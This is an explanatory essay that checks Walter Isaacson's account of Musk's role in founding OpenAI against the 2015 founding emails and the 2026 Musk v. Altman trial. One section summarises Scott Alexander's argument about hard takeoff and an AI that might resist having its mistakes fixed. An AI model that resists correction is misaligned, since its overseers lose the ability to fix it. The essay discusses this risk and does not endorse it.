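# Walter Isaacson's account of Elon Musk's part in founding OpenAI

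## What the biography says and what it was built from

*Elon Musk*, Walter Isaacson's biography of the head of Tesla and SpaceX, came out on 12 September 2023. In the chapter "Artificial Intelligence: OpenAI, 2012–2015", Isaacson describes how Musk helped start OpenAI, the lab that later made ChatGPT. Isaacson is a history professor at Tulane University and a former editor of Time magazine, and he had already written biographies of Steve Jobs, Benjamin Franklin and Albert Einstein. Musk sued OpenAI a few months after the book's publication. The lawsuit revealed private messages the founders exchanged in the lab's first months, so readers can now compare them with Isaacson's chapter.

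Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, was running the start-up investor Y Combinator in 2015. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, is OpenAI's president. Ilya Sutskever left a research job at Google to become OpenAI's chief scientist. Larry Page co-founded Google and had been a close friend of Musk's. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, a London AI lab that Google bought in 2014.

### The story

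Isaacson's account begins at a conference in 2012, where Musk met Hassabis. Later, in the canteen of the SpaceX factory, Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid ruined the Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, then invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor its work. He raised the worry with Page, who dismissed it, and the two argued about it at Musk's birthday party in 2013. At the end of that year, Musk heard that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the sale, and at a party in Los Angeles they shut themselves in an upstairs closet for an hour to plead with Hassabis over Skype. Google announced the purchase in January 2014. Page agreed to a safety council with Musk as a member, but it met only once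 and Musk thought it worthless.

Musk began to warn the public about AI and held dinners to discuss how to counter Google. The guests included Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman, old colleagues from PayPal. In May 2015 he urged President Obama to regulate the technology, but concluded that Obama understood but would do nothing. Isaacson writes that Musk then turned to Sam Altman. At a small dinner in Palo Alto, they decided to found a nonprofit lab that would release its software as open source, free for anyone to use and change. They believed many competing AI systems would be safer than a few under corporate control. Thiel and Hoffman helped Musk fund the lab. Musk and Altman then hired Sutskever away from Google, and by Musk's account, Page refused to see Musk again.

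In Isaacson's account, Musk drives nearly every step. Hassabis alarms him, Page and Obama let him down, and so he goes to Altman. Isaacson names only Musk and Altman at the dinner where they agreed on the lab. In an interview with GeekWire the week the book was published, Isaacson simplified the story further, saying that Google gets DeepMind and Musk "starts working with Sam Altman and says, 'Let's do OpenAI'".

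### Two years at Musk's side

Isaacson described his terms for the biography a week after its publication, in an interview before The Economic Club of Washington, D.C. (2023). Antonio Gracias, an investor and old friend of Musk's, had arranged a phone call between the two men that lasted an hour and a half. Isaacson said that a few interviews would not be enough. He wanted to spend one week a month at Musk's side for two years, in every meeting. Musk would have no control over the book and could not read it in advance. Musk answered "OK" and announced the biography on Twitter before Isaacson had told his publisher. Isaacson gave the Los Angeles Times (2023) essentially the same terms, but described the access more broadly, as "at all times, at all meetings". Musk excluded him only from classified discussions.

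Musk therefore had no veto, and by Isaacson's account he never asked for one. The encyclopedia entry *Elon Musk (Isaacson book)* quotes Isaacson as saying "he never told me not to put anything in the book". That independence is valuable, but Isaacson's access began in about 2021, too late for him to witness a dinner in 2015. He was sitting with Musk on a patio in Austin when Musk decided to start his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, and could write down what he saw. For the founding of OpenAI, he had to rely on other people's memories, which were six to eight years old, and on what was already in print.

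According to the publisher's synopsis, reprinted by the bookseller Blackwell's, the book draws on interviews with Musk and his family, friends, colleagues and adversaries. Three people speak to Isaacson directly in the founding story. Hassabis describes the first meeting. Altman describes a three-hour tour of the SpaceX factory, where some engineers looked away when they saw Musk coming. Musk supplies most of the rest, including the motive for the lab and the comparison with Linux, the free operating system.

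Isaacson puts these quotations in the present tense ("Musk says") and marks what he has borrowed. Musk's description of AI as "our biggest existential threat" comes from a 2014 MIT symposium. His argument that the best defence against misuse is to give AI to as many people as possible comes from an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, published in December 2015 as OpenAI launched. The Levy interview gets only one sentence in the chapter, but it is valuable because Musk gave it before he had any quarrel with OpenAI.

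The evidence for Page's side is weaker. Isaacson paraphrases Page's half of the birthday argument without indicating who remembered it. He reports Page's anger over Sutskever in Musk's words: "Larry felt betrayed and was really mad at me" (quoted in Thier, 2023, *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*). Isaacson may have spoken to Page without quoting him, as biographers often do. Still, the only person he quotes who witnessed both the argument and the end of the friendship is Musk, who was a party to them.

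Some people will know the story only from Time, which printed Isaacson's *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023) six days before the book appeared. It is a shorter adaptation that joins the founding to material on Twitter and xAI from much later in the biography. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, a post by the blogger Greenspun, reproduces the book's own paragraphs, and comparing them with Time's version shows that Time left out the factory tour, the money from Thiel and Hoffman, the Levy quotation, Sutskever's hiring, and an argument that a crowd of independent AI bots would stop the bad ones. Without the factory tour, Time doesn't quote Altman on the years before OpenAI. Its one quotation from him is a comment on Musk's character, made to the journalist Kara Swisher, that Musk is "a jerk" but, roughly, one who "really does care". It doesn't quote Sutskever or Brockman.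 The adaptation is therefore closer than the book to a story told by Musk and Hassabis, and it is a poor substitute for the book on who paid or who joined.

### The Starlink correction

Reviewers' main complaint about the method was that Isaacson was too close to his subject. Platformer's *Nine wild details from the new Elon Musk biography* made this criticism mildly. The reviewer, who had covered Musk's takeover of Twitter, wrote that Isaacson's view of it "skews much closer to Musk's than mine does", especially in portraying the old Twitter as a kind of day-care centre for adults. The review also acknowledged that anyone looking for evidence of Musk's blunders there would find plenty.

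One passage shows how that can go wrong. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, kept Ukraine's forces connected after Russia invaded in 2022. That September, Musk called Isaacson and told him that Ukraine was trying to use Starlink to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea, and that he would not allow it. Isaacson wrote that Musk had switched the service off along the Crimean coast that night. Musk later told him that the service had never been on there, and that he had refused a plea to turn it on. The Washington Post, which had run an adaptation of the passage, printed a correction. *Elon Musk's biography author Walter Isaacson is already forced to correct one controversial detail* (Hetzner, 2023) had reported Isaacson's correction by 11 September, a day before the book went on sale.

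Isaacson told GeekWire, "I made a mistake", and explained that he had put his own interpretation on what Musk said. He also told the Economic Club that the correction didn't change the main point, since Musk alone had the power to let the attack succeed or fail. He is right about Musk's power, but the way the error arose is more worrying for anyone who wants to use the OpenAI chapter. Isaacson was following the event as it happened and was in contact with Musk, yet he filled a gap in Musk's account of the decision with a guess, then learned from Musk that the guess was wrong.

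Isaacson's general defence is that he tells stories and lets readers decide what to make of Musk. "I'm not trying to preach at you", he told GeekWire. He wrote the book in short chronological chapters because Musk jumps between companies from one day to the next, and he was amused that somebody had called it a 600-page book for the TikTok generation. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Walter Isaacson*, he compares himself to Boswell, Samuel Johnson's companion and biographer, and calls close observation his talent.

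This defence works quite well for the character portrait. A reader who sees Musk berate an engineer at ten on a Friday night can form an opinion of him. The defence works much less well for the founding of OpenAI, where the dispute is over who proposed what, when, and to whom. A reader can't judge that from scenes alone and needs a second witness or a document.

In April 2026, shortly before the trial, Isaacson spoke on CNBC's *Squawk Box* about Musk, his main source. He said he had watched Musk's face go into "demon mode", as people around Musk call his dark moods, every time Musk talked about feeling betrayed by Altman. Webull's *Elon Musk's Biographer Explains How Sam Altman Triggered Elon's 'Demon Mode'* reproduces the remarks. Isaacson thought a settlement unlikely because the quarrel was about more than money. If he was recalling the years he spent on the book, Musk already had a grievance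 against Altman when he described how the two of them had begun.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then took the dispute to federal court that August. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit meant for the good of humanity into a business that made insiders rich. Altman's side answered that Musk wanted to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The trial opened in Oakland at the end of April 2026 and lasted three weeks.

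On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find, unanimously, that Musk had missed the three-year time limit for suing. The jury was advisory, so the judge was free to reject its finding (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the case, along with a related claim against Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. Fortune (2026) reported that the court dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as "untimely", without ruling on their merits.

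Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult. But the unusual use of an advisory jury may give his lawyers something to argue. A law professor told Bloomberg Law that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026).

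None of this settles who founded OpenAI. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and never reached the accusations themselves. They did find that Musk had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years before he sued, so in 2021 at the latest. In the biography, Isaacson writes that in February 2023 Musk summoned Altman to Twitter's offices with OpenAI's founding documents and demanded to know how a charity could legally become a profit-making company. The scene may well have happened as described, but by the jury's finding, Musk had already known for well over a year about the conduct he was challenging.

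The trial also added detail about a period that Isaacson covers briefly. In the Time adaptation, Musk tries to fold OpenAI into Tesla, the team refuses, Musk breaks with them in 2018, and Altman then starts a for-profit arm. Michigan Public places the turn towards profit earlier. By 2017, the founders were convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, but Musk wanted control of it and the others would not agree.

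### Emails, a journal and sworn testimony

Three kinds of evidence came out after the biography, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

The founding emails are the best source for 2015. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote them that year and early the next, before there was a fortune at stake. Because the emails are dated, they can show who raised an idea first, which nobody can reliably remember after ten years. But each side in Musk's lawsuit chose which emails to use. OpenAI published some to answer the suit, and Musk's lawyers used others to support it. Press accounts can repeat the resulting slant. OPB's *Musk vs. Altman* (2026), for example, relied on statements OpenAI had posted online to explain why the founders had wanted rich investors so early. A trial exhibit is somewhat safer to rely on than a company's web page, because the other side can produce the rest of the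 thread. The emails also don't record what people said in person, such as over dinner.

Brockman's private journal, which also surfaced through the lawsuit, is good evidence of what he thought and hoped when he wrote each entry. It is much weaker evidence of what Musk or Altman intended, because he was guessing about that.

Unlike Isaacson's interviewees, witnesses at the trial spoke under oath and faced hostile questions. But they were recalling events from a decade earlier and had a great deal to lose. Musk, who owned a competitor, was asking the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to make OpenAI and Microsoft hand over as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's own nonprofit foundation. Their testimony is strongest where it hurts the person giving it or where both sides accept the same fact. For example, both sides accepted that Musk gave OpenAI $38 million, and Sarah Eddy,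 a lawyer for the OpenAI defendants, argued only that the money had come without conditions.

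## How Musk and Altman came to start a lab together

Isaacson's account relies heavily on small connecting words to present each event as Musk's reason for the next. After the birthday quarrel with Page, Musk is "therefore dismayed" by Google's plan to buy DeepMind. The safety council disappoints him, "so" he begins to hold his own dinners. Obama won't act, and Musk "then turned to Sam Altman". This explanation works only if the events happened in that order.

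The founding emails, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, show the day Altman approached Musk. In The New York Times, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) dated the quarrel and the safety meeting in *Ego, fear and money*, drawing on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs. On his blog, Brockman gave the month of the founding dinner.

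| Event, in Isaacson's order | Isaacson's date | Date from other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis warns Musk about AI, and Musk puts $5 million into DeepMind | 2012 | About 2012 |
| Musk and Page quarrel at a birthday party | 2013 | July 2015 |
| Musk tries to stop Google from buying DeepMind | Late 2013 to January 2014 | No conflict |
| The safety council meets at SpaceX | Some time after January 2014 | 14 August 2015 |
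| Musk sees Obama | May 2015 | 2015 |
| Musk turns to Altman | After the Obama meeting | Altman writes to Musk on 25 May 2015 |
| Musk and Altman decide on the lab over dinner | 2015 | August 2015, two months after they agreed on a plan |

### Altman's two emails

Altman emailed Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", a reference to the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and guessed that it could attract many of the fifty or so best people in the field. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

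On 24 June Altman sent Musk a plan for a lab that would try to build the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". It would start with seven to ten people in a spare YC building in Mountain View. Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz would govern it, and somebody else would run the team. Altman also set out who would own the technology and how much of the work to publish. Musk replied late that night, "Agree on all".

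In the June email, Altman also asked Musk, "Will you be involved somehow in addition to just governance?" He suggested that Musk might visit the researchers about once a month, and added that even his public support would help with recruiting. This is hard to reconcile with Isaacson's version, because it reads more like a message to a backer Altman hoped to win over than to the man who had thought of the project. Musk's testimony is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Courthouse News reported that when his own lawyer asked him who Moskovitz was, he said, "I think he was Zuckerberg's roommate". Almost eleven years had passed, but he doesn't sound like someone who had helped to choose the five.

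The emails have a gap between 25 May and 24 June. If Musk and Altman had their conversation then, some of the plan may have been Musk's. They had certainly discussed something, because Altman mentions "the regulation letter", apparently a public call for limits on AI, as if Musk already knew about it. He also offers to leave his name off. So Musk could have suggested a lab in person before Altman ever wrote. But the email archive contains no earlier proposal from him, and neither do the exhibits from the trial's first week listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

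Musk told the jury that he had met Obama in 2015 to explain his fears, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), which supports Isaacson on the year. Neither account gives a day, so the meeting may have come before or after Altman's first email and can't confirm Isaacson's order of events. On the written evidence, though, it was Altman who approached Musk. Isaacson didn't have the emails but had Altman as a source, and it is unclear whether Altman never mentioned approaching Musk or Isaacson left it out.

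### The safety meeting at SpaceX

Metz and colleagues, citing three people familiar with the meeting, write that DeepMind's ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. This must be Isaacson's "safety council", whose first meeting he also places at SpaceX, with Page, Hassabis, Reid Hoffman and Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, attending. Musk had by then been corresponding with Altman for eleven weeks, so disappointment with the council can't have led him to seek Altman out, though it may have made him more determined.

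The two accounts also differ on why the board existed. In Isaacson's, Page agrees to create it after Musk fails to stop the sale, so it looks like a concession to Musk. Metz and colleagues attribute it to DeepMind's founders, who would sell only if the buyer accepted an independent board of technologists and ethicists and kept their technology out of military use. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. Hassabis appears much more careful about safety in this account than in Isaacson's, where he gives the first warning but most of the later concern comes from Musk.

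Hassabis came to see the meeting as a betrayal. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him describes his anger that DeepMind had included Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and that they had listened to its plans and then used what they heard to "double-cross him". His larger objection was that a second lab ended his hope that the best researchers would build powerful AI together in one team, an idea that people likened to the Manhattan Project. Altman had made the same comparison in May, for a project meant to beat Google, DeepMind's owner.

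The emails strengthen Hassabis's complaint about Musk. Musk had agreed to a plan for a competitor seven weeks before the meeting where he heard DeepMind's plans, and neither Isaacson nor Metz and colleagues describe him telling the others there about it. The case against Hoffman is weaker, because he isn't among the five governors in Altman's June email and may have known nothing of the project in August. It is also hard to say what either man could have taken from the meeting, since the new lab's purpose and first outline were already in writing.

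Mallaby talked with Hassabis for over thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' page on *The Infinity Machine* (2026), and also drew on critics and rivals, including Sutskever and Hassabis's estranged co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman. But on the question of who behaved badly at SpaceX, he is conveying Hassabis's feelings, much as Isaacson conveys Musk's.

### The quarrel with Page

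Metz and colleagues set the argument at a three-day party in Napa Valley for Musk's 44th birthday, in July 2015. After dinner on the first night, Musk and Page sat down by a fire pit, and some of the thirty or more guests came closer to listen. Page, who has a vocal cord ailment, spoke in a whisper. He predicted that people would merge with intelligent machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best won. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk later called the insult "the last straw".

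Isaacson also describes a birthday party for Musk in Napa Valley, but dates it two years earlier. In his account, Page says that machines surpassing people would just be the next stage of evolution, and accuses Musk of being a "specist". Musk answers that he is indeed "pro-human". The setting, argument and insult match so closely that both accounts probably describe the same night. The later date has better support, since Metz and colleagues interviewed two guests from the 2015 party, while Isaacson gives no source for his date.

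There may still have been more than one quarrel. Isaacson writes that Musk often stayed at Page's house and raised the subject almost obsessively in their late-night conversations. In remarks that Thier quotes, Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in April 2023 that OpenAI exists because he used to stay with Page and talk about AI safety into the night. Having argued about this for years, they could easily have done so at two birthdays, and Page could have used the same word both times.

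Under oath, Musk reduced all this to one remark: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Roytburg dates the conversation to 2015 but does not quote Musk giving that year. Musk also made Page sound harsher than before. He testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine so long as AI survived, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* noted at the time that Page had not commented, so the public has heard only Musk's account.

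If the quarrel took place in July 2015, the sworn version cannot explain why Musk started the lab, because he had already written "Agree on all" on 24 June. The insult also could not have made him fight the DeepMind sale in 2013. Metz and colleagues, who published before the emails came out, have the same problem because they also go from the quarrel to the dinner and then to OpenAI.

If Isaacson's date is right, his order of events still holds, but Musk then stayed friends with Page for about two more years and founded no lab until Altman wrote to him. The insult makes more sense as the reason Musk became more committed during 2015. In May he thought Altman's idea was "probably worth a conversation". By November he told Altman that he would have to "bite the bullet on admitting real involvement", and that this would shock many people.

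### The dinner

Isaacson makes a tiny mistake in placing the dinner in Palo Alto. Sutskever told Haikara, in *This U of T alum is leading AI research*, that he had forgotten the restaurant's name, but he placed it on Sand Hill Road in neighboring Menlo Park. Metz and colleagues say the dinner was at the Rosewood hotel, and a fuller copy of their article, *Ego, Fear and Money*, adds that the group ate in a private room.

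Isaacson's guest list for the dinner is a bigger problem. In his post, Brockman names Musk, Altman, Sutskever and himself, along with "a handful of others". He dates the dinner to August 2015 without giving the day, so it may have been before or after the SpaceX meeting on the 14th. Brockman wrote that everyone arrived with their own ideas, but that Musk and Altman had "a crisp vision" of safe AI for the benefit of humanity. After the dinner, Brockman and Altman began to assemble a team.

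This sounds like two people presenting a plan to the researchers and engineers they would need. Musk and Altman had agreed on the outline of a lab in June, so Isaacson's claim that they decided that evening to found one is hard to believe. They still had no one to do the work. Brockman's recollection deserves some trust because he credits both men with the vision and wrote his account long before Musk sued him.

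The founders were still trading suggestions for the lab's name in November, though Isaacson makes it sound as though the lab had its name from the start. Musk proposed "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind, and Altman offered "Axon" or something connected with the computing pioneer Alan Turing. On 20 November Altman was still calling the project "YC AI". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* reports Brockman's testimony that it was originally supposed to be YC's research arm. The Time adaptation of the biography introduces Altman as a software entrepreneur, sports-car enthusiast and survivalist, without mentioning that he ran YC or that the lab began as a YC project.

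### Whose idea it was

Musk replies that he was worried about Google long before Altman wrote to him, and the evidence for that is very good. He broke his own informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run to put money into DeepMind, and he tried to stop its sale. In his first lawsuit, he dated his alarm about corporate control of AI to that episode, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission*. In October 2014 he was warning the public. His earlier biographer, Ashlee Vance, whose book came out in 2015, wrote that Musk had come to fear Page "may very well be working on the end of mankind", a line that Thier quotes. Vance was writing before OpenAI existed, so the quarrel over it could not have coloured his account.

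Altman never explains in his first email why it would be bad for Google to build AI first, presumably because he thought Musk already shared this worry.

Mallaby's account of Musk's motives is less flattering. In it, Musk is still bitter a year after DeepMind turned him down, and he calls Hassabis an evil genius, citing a computer game called Evil Genius that Hassabis had once worked on. Musk may also have helped bring about DeepMind's sale to Google, which he opposed. Isaacson writes that Musk described DeepMind to Page a few weeks after having lunch with Hassabis, and Mallaby writes that Musk's boasts about his investment may have encouraged Google to buy the company. Musk's fear could still have been sincere, even if he also resented Hassabis.

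Altman had a motive too. Timelines Wiki lists a post on the subject that he published on his blog on 25 February 2015, three months before he wrote to Musk.

On the witness stand, Musk said, "I came up with the idea, the name", according to Dawn, and "Without me, it would not exist", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Altman had texted him in February 2023, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you", in a message that Fortune (2026) reproduced before the trial. Altman was trying to placate Musk at the time and called him his hero in the same message, so some of this may be flattery. But it was a risky thing to put in writing, and it fits what is known of Musk's money and influence.

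The claim to the idea is much weaker, and Musk's own lawyers had contradicted it. The federal *Complaint* (2024) refers to "the idea Altman sold Musk", meaning a nonprofit backed by Musk that would be a counterweight to DeepMind. Musk had reason to credit Altman with the idea when claiming to have been deceived, and to credit himself when telling a jury what he had contributed. Altman's email of May 2015 was written for neither purpose, and it agrees with the complaint. The origin of the name is harder to settle, since the November emails have Musk proposing "Freemind" and don't show who thought of "OpenAI".

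Altman also wrote the first plan, though Musk changed it a good deal before the launch. When Altman asked him for money in October, Musk replied that they had to discuss governance first, because he didn't want to fund something that went "in what turns out to be the wrong direction". On 20 November he told Altman that the lab should be independent of YC, Altman's firm, and not "what sounds like a subsidiary", and by December he had separated it from the firm. On 8 December he drafted the opening paragraphs of the public announcement, including much of the lab's statement of purpose, and The Verge found that the final text stayed close to his draft.

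## Why the lab was to be nonprofit and open source

Isaacson explains at some length why the lab was to be open source, but hardly says why it was to be a nonprofit. He writes that the founders wanted to counter Google's growing dominance of AI. At their dinner, Musk and Altman decided that it would be better to have many independent AI systems than a few controlled by big corporations, because competing systems would check one another. In the passage that Greenspun reproduces, Isaacson compares this to people working together to stop wrongdoers. By his account, this is why Musk wanted OpenAI to be "truly open", with source code that anyone could use to build a system. Musk's example was Linux, which no company controls.

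Musk also wanted to tie AI closely to people. He thought each system would be less likely to go rogue and develop its own aims if it were an extension of somebody's will. Isaacson presents this as one of the reasons Musk later founded Neuralink, a company meant to connect brains to computers.

Musk and Altman did argue this way in 2015, though Altman deserves more of the credit than Isaacson gives him. In the launch interview with Steven Levy, Altman made the comparison with wrongdoers. He said that most humans are good and together they contain the bad ones, so many AIs could do the same. He had also written to Musk on 24 June, well before the dinner, that the lab should use AI for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". The idea about human will looks more like Musk's own, since in the founding emails it first appears in his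 draft of the launch announcement.

The comparison with wrongdoers works only if the AIs are about equally capable. Citizens can restrain a criminal because the criminal is about as strong as any one of them. Brockman included this condition in March 2016, when he wrote that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep a bad actor in check. Isaacson leaves out this condition, which is the weakest point in the argument.

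### Alexander's objection

Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the plan in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Levy had asked whether open AI would empower a "Dr. Evil". Alexander was more afraid of a superintelligent machine that nobody controlled. He thought that if anyone could control such a machine, even an evil person, the outcome would be better than the one he expected.

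He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as it takes to be confident of its safety, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves years, so Dr. Amoral wins if they start even. Dr. Good can win only with a lead, perhaps because the best researchers have all joined the careful side. If Dr. Good publishes every discovery, that lead disappears, because Dr. Amoral can download the design and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

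Alexander's argument depends on two assumptions. The first is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from modest to superhuman ability too fast for anyone to adjust. He draws an analogy with evolution. By his figures, it took twenty million years to get from horned cows to hominids with spears, and then only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. The second assumption is that a powerful AI will be hard to control. Programs do what programmers wrote, which is often different from what the programmers meant, and an AI cleverer than its makers might resist having its mistakes fixed. Alexander concedes that if AI improves slowly and people can correct it as they go, there will probably be many roughly equal systems, and OpenAI's plan will make sense.

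Musk's idea about human will doesn't solve this problem. It depends on an AI reliably doing what its owner wants, and Alexander's complaint is that nobody knew how to make one do that. Neuralink was at least a proposal for how to do it, but it came later.

Alexander is less convincing about concentrated power. He expects governments to break up an AI monopoly, as they once threatened to break up Microsoft, and says that even Google taking over the world would be much less bad than human extinction. Extinction would be worse, but a smaller disaster can deserve more attention if it is much more likely. In *Clopen AI*, an overview of the debate, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI.

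Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources. If so, a careless amateur couldn't just download one and turn it on, though a careless company or government still could. The need for such resources would also weaken Musk's comparison with Linux, which runs on an ordinary computer, because open code does little to spread power if hardly anyone can afford the machines to run it.

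*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later critique, objects to the lab's existence as well as its openness. It argues that a close competitor pressures DeepMind to hurry, and that published results help create more competitors, some of whom may care less about safety. Hassabis had similar reasons for wanting a single team.

### "Yup"

On 2 January 2016 an unnamed correspondent emailed Musk to congratulate him on a rocket landing and ask for his answer to Alexander's post. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever within minutes, and Sutskever replied in under an hour. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

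Sutskever agreed with Alexander that if a hard takeoff occurred, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He therefore thought the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

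Sutskever did think that the lab should share everything for the time being, but his reason was "recruitment purposes", very different from the reason Isaacson gives. In March 2024 OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange to argue that Musk understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The quotation in the body of its post stops just before the words about recruitment.

A one-word reply sent five minutes later is thin evidence of what Musk believed. But it fits everything else he agreed to:

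- In June 2015, Altman proposed "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". A foundation would own the technology, and its five governors would settle any doubts about how to use it. Both points were in the plan that Musk accepted in full.
- On 20 November, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the lab released anything that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". Musk objected to other parts of the same email and left this one alone.
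- In March 2016, a fact checker for the magazine Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted an answer saying that this was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He sent the draft to Musk, who replied, "Sounds good".

The founders were planning something much more cautious than Linux, whose users don't need a board's permission. A few trusted people would decide what was safe to release.

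They were less cautious in public. "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone", Altman told Levy. OpenAI (2015) was more careful in its launch statement, where it said it would "strongly" encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents, but didn't use the phrase "open source". Its certificate of incorporation, which it later filed in California with its *Initial Registration Form (2017)*, committed the lab only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

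The word "safely" has since disappeared from OpenAI's launch statement. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the statement on the day of the launch, including the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording a day later. OpenAI's own page now has only "as possible". The omission is odd because "safely" supports OpenAI's argument that openness always had limits.

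"Truly open" therefore fairly summarizes what Altman told the public, but poorly summarizes what the founders had agreed. It also resembles how Musk was describing the lab by the time Isaacson was following him. Fortune (2023) quotes a February 2023 tweet in which Musk said he had put "Open" in the name because the lab was created as open source. Seven years earlier, he had said "Yup" to a different explanation of the name. Isaacson couldn't have known about the emails, but the launch statement was public and should have made him hesitate to use the word "truly".

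Musk acknowledged at the trial that xAI had not open-sourced its latest models, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). This is weaker evidence, since people change their minds and companies face different pressures.

### Nonprofit or C corp

Altman suggested a nonprofit in his first email to Musk, in May 2015. The technology would belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit", but the people building it would earn what they might at a successful start-up. By June he planned to give researchers a competitive salary and shares in YC, so that their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built.

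On 20 November Musk told Altman that combining YC stock with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives", and added, "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit." A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.

In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) put this email at the start of a timeline under the title "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit". The title overstates Musk's position in 2015. He wrote "probably", he was complaining about how to pay staff, and he wanted to keep a nonprofit alongside the company. But the email shows that he had no fixed objection to a profit-making lab, and he didn't ask for the nonprofit to control it.

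Eighteen days later he drafted the announcement of a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". It would spread AI widely, "as an extension of all individual human wills", and keep AI's power from becoming too concentrated. Altman shortened the draft within about an hour but kept those ideas. The same day, 8 December, a lawyer incorporated OpenAI in Delaware as a charity whose property could never benefit a director, an officer or any other private person.

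The emails don't include Musk's reason for dropping the C corp. He may have deferred to Altman, or decided that a charity would appeal more to researchers. The nonprofit form, like the promise to publish, was partly a way to recruit. Musk told Altman that "the whole point" of the announcement was to attract top talent, and in his draft he admitted that the pay was low and hoped that the best people would care more about the goal and the structure.

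At the trial, Musk said of OpenAI, "I could've started it as a for-profit and I specifically chose not to", according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). He also testified that he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and that the answer was "An open-source nonprofit". OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, then questioned him about the 2015 emails. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Musk complained that the questions were "designed to trick me" and said that any simple answer would mislead the jury. When the judge asked whether OpenAI had started as a nonprofit in December 2015, he agreed that it had, which was true but didn't explain why he had recommended something else in November.

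Elsewhere in his testimony, Musk gave a better answer, saying that a for-profit could help the nonprofit but "it can't become the main thing" (quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* (2026)). The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he also expected profits to be limited and the for-profit to end once somebody had achieved AGI. This position is coherent and explains why he could accept some outside investment and still sue. But nothing like it appears in the November email, which puts the company first, with the nonprofit running alongside it.

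### The talks of 2017 and the break

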